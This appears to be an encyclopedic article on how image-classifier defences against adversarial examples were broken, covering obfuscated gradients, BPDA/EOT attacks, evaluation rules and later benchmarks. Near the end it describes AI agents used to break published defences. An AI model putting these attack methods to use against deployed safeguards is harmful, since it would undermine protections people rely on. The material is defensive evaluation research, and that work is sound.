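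The claims in the two adversarial training papers held up because the models left the gradient usable, so the new techniques had no gradient problem to fix, and because the researchers had already tested the models with strong attacks that use the gradient. Athalye and colleagues could not substantially lower the figures claimed for the Madry group's method, but they noted that it was hard to scale to ImageNet and that training on ℓ∞ examples gave only limited protection against other kinds of change. Cascade adversarial training reuses adversarial examples made against an earlier model. Its claim survived partly because it was modest compared with the Madry group's method, which kept over 70% accuracy at the same budget of 0.015.

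### The defenders' side

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) arguably doesn't belong on the list. It uses the network's internal activations to measure how an image's distances to its nearest neighbors are spread. The LID paper reported higher values for adversarial examples than for normal images and trained a detector on the difference, but its authors told Athalye's group that they did not intend it as a defense. The group tested how it would perform if used as one. Without LID, six of the remaining eight defenses relied on obfuscated gradients, and the group broke five of those six completely.

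The LID paper reports an attack on its own detector that added the LID score to the attacker's objective and never succeeded. The gradient of that score is based on the image's current neighbors, which change as the attack alters the image. Athalye's group ignored the detector and made adversarial examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. At ε = 0.015, these examples reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2%, and the detector passed 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, separately found that LID was ineffective against examples made on a different network.

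*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) made a narrower claim than the "white-box" label suggests. It tested five ways of altering an image before classification, including JPEG compression and "quilting", which rebuilds the image from small patches of clean ones. The best defense stopped 60% of strong "gray-box" attacks, in which the attacker knows the classifier but not that a defense is in place. Guo, Rana and colleagues told Athalye's group that quilting might do better against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how it works, and that they had included three of the five transformations only as baselines.

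That argument only partly excuses Guo and colleagues. They criticized other methods for violating Kerckhoffs's principle, which requires a system to stay secure when the attacker knows how it works. They also wrote that a complex, random transformation without a derivative would be hard to attack even for someone who knew how it worked. Attacks using EOT on the cropping and BPDA on the other transformations showed that this was wrong.

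In the talk, Athalye and colleagues said that they had reproduced each defense's original results against the weaker attacks and shown their own results to its authors. They acknowledged that their evaluation might still contain mistakes and released their code. They also conceded that they had attacked the parts of some defenses separately, arguing that several weak defenses rarely make a strong one, and that they had usually not tested the defenses in combination with adversarial training. Thermometer encoding and PixelDefend, which they did test that way, gained nothing from the combination, but the other defenses might.

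### Five warning signs

Most of the broken papers devoted about half their length to testing, according to the talk, so neglect doesn't explain the results. Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that an attack is failing because of the gradient and not because the model is robust:

1. An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many. The longer attack has probably got stuck.
2. A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows everything the black-box attacker does and more.
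3. An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images. With no limit, the attacker could replace the image entirely.
4. Random search within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed.
5. A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

The defenders' own results showed some of these signs. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had 67% accuracy against adversarial examples made on a different model, lower than its 80% against the white-box attack. An attack with no limit on the perturbation fooled the strongest version of Defense-GAN less than 5% of the time.

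Other researchers began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defense was sound, although the paper had warned that the signs might not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cited eight papers that used the list this way. Its counterexample was Parametric Noise Injection (PNI), a defense that adds random noise inside a network and learns how much to add. PNI's designers had reported that it showed none of the five signs.

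Popovic's group trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes, using adversarial training with ε = 4/255. Without noise, the network was 50.94% accurate under PGD. One version of PNI raised this to 60.60%. When the attack averaged 25 gradients per step, as EOT does, accuracy fell to 44.50%, below that of the model without noise. The same reversal occurred in all 16 combinations of network, noise setting and budget that they tested.

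A likely reason is that the signs appear when an attack gets stuck, whereas moderate noise only makes it less efficient. PGD still beats a single-step attack and improves with a larger budget, so the test looks normal. Popovic and colleagues recommended adding an EOT attack to the list, but cautioned that even this might not catch every case. Although the signs can expose a bad test, their absence is weak evidence that a defense works.

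### Award and reception

The paper won one of two Best Paper Awards at the 2018 International Conference on Machine Learning, according to ICML (2018). Synced's *ICML 2018 Announces Best Paper Awards* (2018) reported that the conference accepted more than 600 papers. Paper Digest's *Most Influential ICML 2018 Paper* (2026) ranked it the third most influential paper from the conference.

Adrian Colyer's blog post *Obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security* (2018) summarized the paper and drew a more pessimistic conclusion than the paper did. Colyer doubted that anyone would find a robust defense without "a more radical re-think" of image classification, since people recognize objects partly by their meaning and classifiers don't. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) agreed with the paper about thermometer encoding, which it described as a defense that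 relies on gradient masking and that BPDA can circumvent.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the thermometer encoding authors, also recommended the paper as further reading on gradient masking. He did so in a lecture published as *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), which he gave a few weeks before the ICML conference. But he also called the contest over small pixel changes a tool for basic research and "not a current, applied security problem".

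## Later defenses and the rules for testing them

### The CVPR 2018 defenses

In April 2018, two months after the first version of the ICLR analysis, Athalye and Carlini released *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, which tested two defenses from that year's Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR). Both clean up an image before passing it to an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Pixel Deflection replaces some randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones and then smooths out the noise this creates. The High-level Representation Guided Denoiser (HGD) uses a trained neural network to remove the perturbation.

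Neither attack needed a new technique. The pixel replacement in Pixel Deflection has no useful derivative, so Athalye and Carlini used BPDA. HGD is differentiable and has no randomness, so ordinary PGD through the denoiser and the classifier was enough. Both attacks reduced accuracy to 0% at ε = 4/255, a tighter limit than the original papers had considered. Targeted attacks produced the chosen label 97% of the time against Pixel Deflection and 100% of the time against HGD. Because Pixel Deflection is random, a targeted attack on it counted as successful only if the classifier gave the chosen label nine times out of ten.

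HGD's designers had claimed less than the word "white-box" suggests. They wrote that the attacks in their paper should be called oblivious, meaning that the attacker doesn't know about the defense, as in the gray-box tests of the input transformations. Athalye and Carlini answered that security against oblivious attacks "is not useful", because any serious attacker would consider that there might be a defense and try to get around it. Even a black-box attacker may know which defense is in use. Many earlier defenses were already secure against oblivious attacks. Carlini and Wagner had defined the oblivious attacker in 2017 only as an extremely weak opponent, to show that some defenses failed even against it.

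The argument against the claim's value is convincing, but the 0% result doesn't refute the claim, because Athalye and Carlini gave their attacker knowledge that HGD's designers had ruled out. Under guidelines that both helped write a year later, an attack outside a defense's stated threat model can be important research but "is not a break of the defense".

### Adversarial Logit Pairing

Athalye's next target was a paper with a much stronger claim. Adversarial training was hard to scale to ImageNet, but Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) reported in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* that their method of the same name (ALP) raised ImageNet accuracy under white-box PGD attacks from 1.5% to 27.9%.

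Logits are the raw scores a network gives each label before it converts them to probabilities. ALP trains the network to give similar logits to an image and to its attacked version:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ L(θ, x, y) + λ · D( f(θ, x), f(θ, x + δ*) ) ]

Here f gives the logits, D measures how far apart two sets of logits are, δ* is the change the training attack finds, and λ sets the weight of the pairing. The first term rewards correct labels on unaltered images, and the second penalizes any shift in the logits under attack.

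In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye pointed out two ways that adversarial logit pairing (ALP) differs from the Madry group's method. The Madry group's method minimizes the loss on attacked images only, whereas the first term of ALP's loss uses clean images. ALP also trains on targeted attacks instead of searching for the change that increases the loss most.

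They then attacked the ImageNet model that Kannan's group had released. The group's test code ran PGD for 20 steps, and raising this to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. Engstrom and colleagues next ran their own PGD for up to 1,000 steps, or until it converged. At ε = 16/255, the budget in the original claim, accuracy fell to 0.6% and the attack produced the attacker's chosen label 98.6% of the time. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

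To see why the extra steps mattered, they plotted the loss around individual images, moving each image along the sign of its gradient and along a random direction. The loss surface was sometimes bumpier for the ALP network than for an ordinary one. PGD uses only the slope at its current position, so small bumps misdirect many of its steps, and 20 steps may not be enough to get past them. The ALP network took longer to attack than an undefended one, but at this budget the accuracy of both fell to roughly 0%.

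No part of ALP's design blocks the gradient the way rounding does, so BPDA was not needed. The network had learned a bumpy loss surface in training, plausibly because the pairing term penalizes only the changes the training attack finds. A surface that makes a short attack fail lowers that penalty just as real robustness would.

Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but told Athalye's group that the figures in their paper came from different models, which they had not released and were still investigating. The 0.6% therefore applies to the public model, and outsiders could not check the 27.9%.

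Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, raised a different objection, that Engstrom and colleagues had tested a single model, trained on clean examples, although Kannan's group mainly recommended combining ALP with training on half clean and half adversarial images. Mosbach and colleagues trained such models on three datasets, including Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They searched over PGD's step size and number of steps, and restarted the attack from many random points. The table gives the models' accuracy under the strongest attack, at ε = 76.5/255 for MNIST and 16/255 for the other datasets.

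| Data | Half adversarial | Half adversarial, with ALP | Fully adversarial | Fully adversarial, with ALP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 88.2% | 89.9% | 88.0% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.3% | 10.5% | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 9.4% | 13.5% | 16.3% | 16.5% |

ALP added 1.7 to 4.1 points to half-adversarial training. It added almost nothing to fully adversarial training and did some harm there on MNIST. Each figure comes from 1,000 images, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Mosbach and colleagues also left open whether the gains reflected real robustness or only a more distorted loss surface. Kannan's group had released a second model, fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet, and its accuracy under attack fell from 31.8% to 3.6%. Mosbach's results therefore support Athalye's group's finding that the original claim was overstated.

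The same paper by Kannan's group had proposed logit squeezing, a method that needs less computation, and it did worse. On MNIST, its accuracy was 70.6% under PGD with the usual settings, 54.1% under a black-box attack, and 5.0% under the strongest attack. The black-box attack lowered accuracy more than the usual PGD did, which was one of the five warning signs, but a tester who stopped there would still have overestimated the model's accuracy under the strongest attack about tenfold.

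### Rules for testing a defense

*Obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security* had already set out how designers should test a defense. They should start with a realistic threat model, in which the attacker at least knows the network's architecture and training algorithm and can query it. The claim should be specific enough to disprove, such as 90% accuracy at ε = 0.031 against an attacker with full access. Releasing the code and a trained model lets others try to disprove it. Only four of the nine ICLR defenses had complete code available when Athalye and his co-authors wrote the paper, and they spent five times longer rebuilding the defenses than attacking them.

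The paper also rejects artificial limits on the attacker's computation, such as a cap below several thousand steps. If an attack succeeds equally often on two models but takes one second on the first and ten on the second, the second model is no more robust. ALP's test stopped after 20 steps, so an attack that needed more steps appeared to fail.

Finally, the designers should try an adaptive attack once they have settled every detail of the defense. Existing attacks were tuned on existing defenses, so their failure against a new defense is weak evidence that it is robust. If the designers then change the defense to stop the adaptive attack, they need a new adaptive attack for the new version. The paper compares the last adaptive attack to a final evaluation on test data.

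A tester who runs several attacks should report the best one for each image:

mean over x of [ min over a of f(a(x)) ]

Here a(x) is attack a's version of image x, and f is 1 if the model classifies it correctly and 0 if not. Suppose attack A fools images 1 to 4 out of ten and attack B fools images 4 to 8. Accuracy is 60% under A and 50% under B, so a tester who reports the strongest single attack gives 50%. But a white-box attacker can run both on every image and keep whichever works. Together they fool images 1 to 8, so robust accuracy is at most 20%. (In practice the two ways of counting often give similar results.)

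Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, expanded these rules into a guide that they meant to keep updating. Two of its nine authors, Kurakin and Goodfellow, had worked on ALP. According to the guide, a threat model matters for science as well as security, because without one nobody can say what result would prove a claim wrong. The guide lets a defender keep something secret only if, like a cryptographic key, it is easy to replace and impossible to extract through queries. Fresh random numbers for each image qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output doesn't, because an attacker can recover it by comparing the observed output with the expected one.

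Much of the guide is a checklist of mistakes its authors had seen in real evaluations. For example, testers should double the number of attack steps and check that the success rate doesn't rise, a test that might well have exposed the problem with ALP. If a defense is random, they should fix the randomness and confirm that the attack then works. They should try any new attack on a model they have deliberately broken. No model can do better than guessing at ε = 0.5, because an attacker with that budget can turn any image into a plain gray square.

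The authors warned readers not to follow the list mindlessly. They thought some useless defenses would probably pass every item, and noted that some of the strongest known defenses, including the Madry group's, did not.

They also told researchers to compare new defenses with the corrected figures for old ones. If a later attack has cut a claimed 99% to 80%, researchers should cite 80%. They recommended robust-ml.org, a catalog that tracks the progress of defenses, for finding these corrections. But corrections depend on re-testing old defenses, and they estimated that only one paper did this for every ten that proposed new defenses.

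### Retests from 2020 onward

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The group, which did not include Athalye, chose thirteen recent defenses from three leading conferences. Every team had released its code or provided it on request.

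All thirteen defenses still failed. Tramèr and colleagues substantially lowered the accuracy of each one, in most cases to that of a model without the defense. All but one of the teams behind the defenses acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining team did not reply. Tramèr's group chose the defenses for variety, so the results don't give a failure rate for the whole field, but the group did not leave out any defense that withstood its attacks.

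These failures had a different cause from those of 2018. Athalye's group had needed new techniques, but Tramèr and colleagues used only known ones and usually made the attack simpler. Many designers had taken an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defense and reused it without adjusting it to their own. Others had maximized a loss that was a poor measure of the attack's success, so even finding its maximum might not have fooled the model. At least one defense still relied on gradient masking, despite the earlier warning about it. The k-winners-take-all defense, published at ICLR 2020, keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero in order to make the gradient useless.

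Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard, nonetheless uses an automated test, AutoAttack, to compare many models on equal terms. AutoAttack combines white-box and black-box attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, describes it as four attacks with no settings for the tester to choose, so a tester cannot get a flattering result by adjusting them. In a large study, almost all of the robust accuracies measured with AutoAttack were lower than those the designers had originally reported.

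AutoAttack is still a fixed test, so designers can fit a defense to it, deliberately or not. RobustBench's maintainers therefore invite adaptive attacks and list the lowest known accuracy beside the accuracy under AutoAttack. For k-winners-take-all, RobustBench lists 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack and 7.40% after repeated runs of a black-box attack. An adaptive attack reduced accuracy to 0.16% on a different model with the same defense, according to RobustBench.

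A more recent correction changed the top of the leaderboard. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) modified the leading adversarially trained models to suppress small variations of internal values around their mean. They reported that accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack rose from 73.71% to a record 75.28%. Suppressing small variations probably hides the gradient much as rounding does. With BPDA, accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below the original model's 73.71%. A second MeanSparse model fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, also below the 71.07% of the model it was built on.

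In July 2026, after the correction, Bunzel still called MeanSparse the most robust CIFAR-10 model and gave its accuracy as 75.28%. The 2019 guide had advised researchers to stop citing outdated figures like this one.

Language models may make retesting defenses less work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked AI agents to break 51 published implementations of defenses, counting a defense as broken when its accuracy fell below half its normal value. The best agent, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11. It got 31 defenses to run in the required form and obtained gradients for 22, but sometimes failed to find a way around obfuscated gradients. Agents did much better on 24 defenses rewritten as teaching exercises, where the best agent broke 18. In the version published at ICML later that year, Carlini and colleagues reported that a combination of agents broke 37% of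 the real implementations and 87% of the exercises. These results are for models from 2025, so they are poor evidence of what agents can do now.

The project also showed a weakness in the rule about releasing code, since code that made a claim testable in 2018 may no longer work. The researchers could reproduce only 46 of 211 papers with public code. Most of the other papers' code would not run after a few hours of effort, usually because of outdated software libraries or missing instructions.

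In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) judged that robustness even to small perturbations remained largely unsolved and that many evaluations still lacked rigor. They argued that safeguards for language models are even harder to test with adaptive attacks, because researchers can't define success or limit the attacker as precisely.

### Adversarial training since 2018

Adversarial training, which Athalye's group could not break in 2018, has improved since then. In April 2026, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 was 73.71%, according to RobustBench. Athalye and his co-authors had measured 47% for the Madry group's model at almost the same budget. AutoAttack has since lowered that model's figure to 44.04%, so the like-for-like gain is about 30 percentage points.

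Much of the gain came with larger networks and more data. The leading model trained on 300 million synthetic images in addition to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Robust accuracy may also have a ceiling below 100%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites work in which it levels off near 90% as models and datasets grow, partly because some of the altered images fool people too.

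The method now also works on ImageNet, at least for small changes. The 30 ImageNet models that Bunzel examined had an average robust accuracy of 46.69% at ε = 4/255, a quarter of the limit in the ALP dispute.

Making a model robust still reduces its accuracy on unaltered images somewhat. Bunzel compared CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard with normally trained networks of the same or a similar design and found that the robust models were 7.6 points less accurate on average. More than half of the study's matches were approximate, but the exact CIFAR-10 matches gave a similar gap of 7.9 points. The leading model classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, against 99.5% for the best normally trained model.
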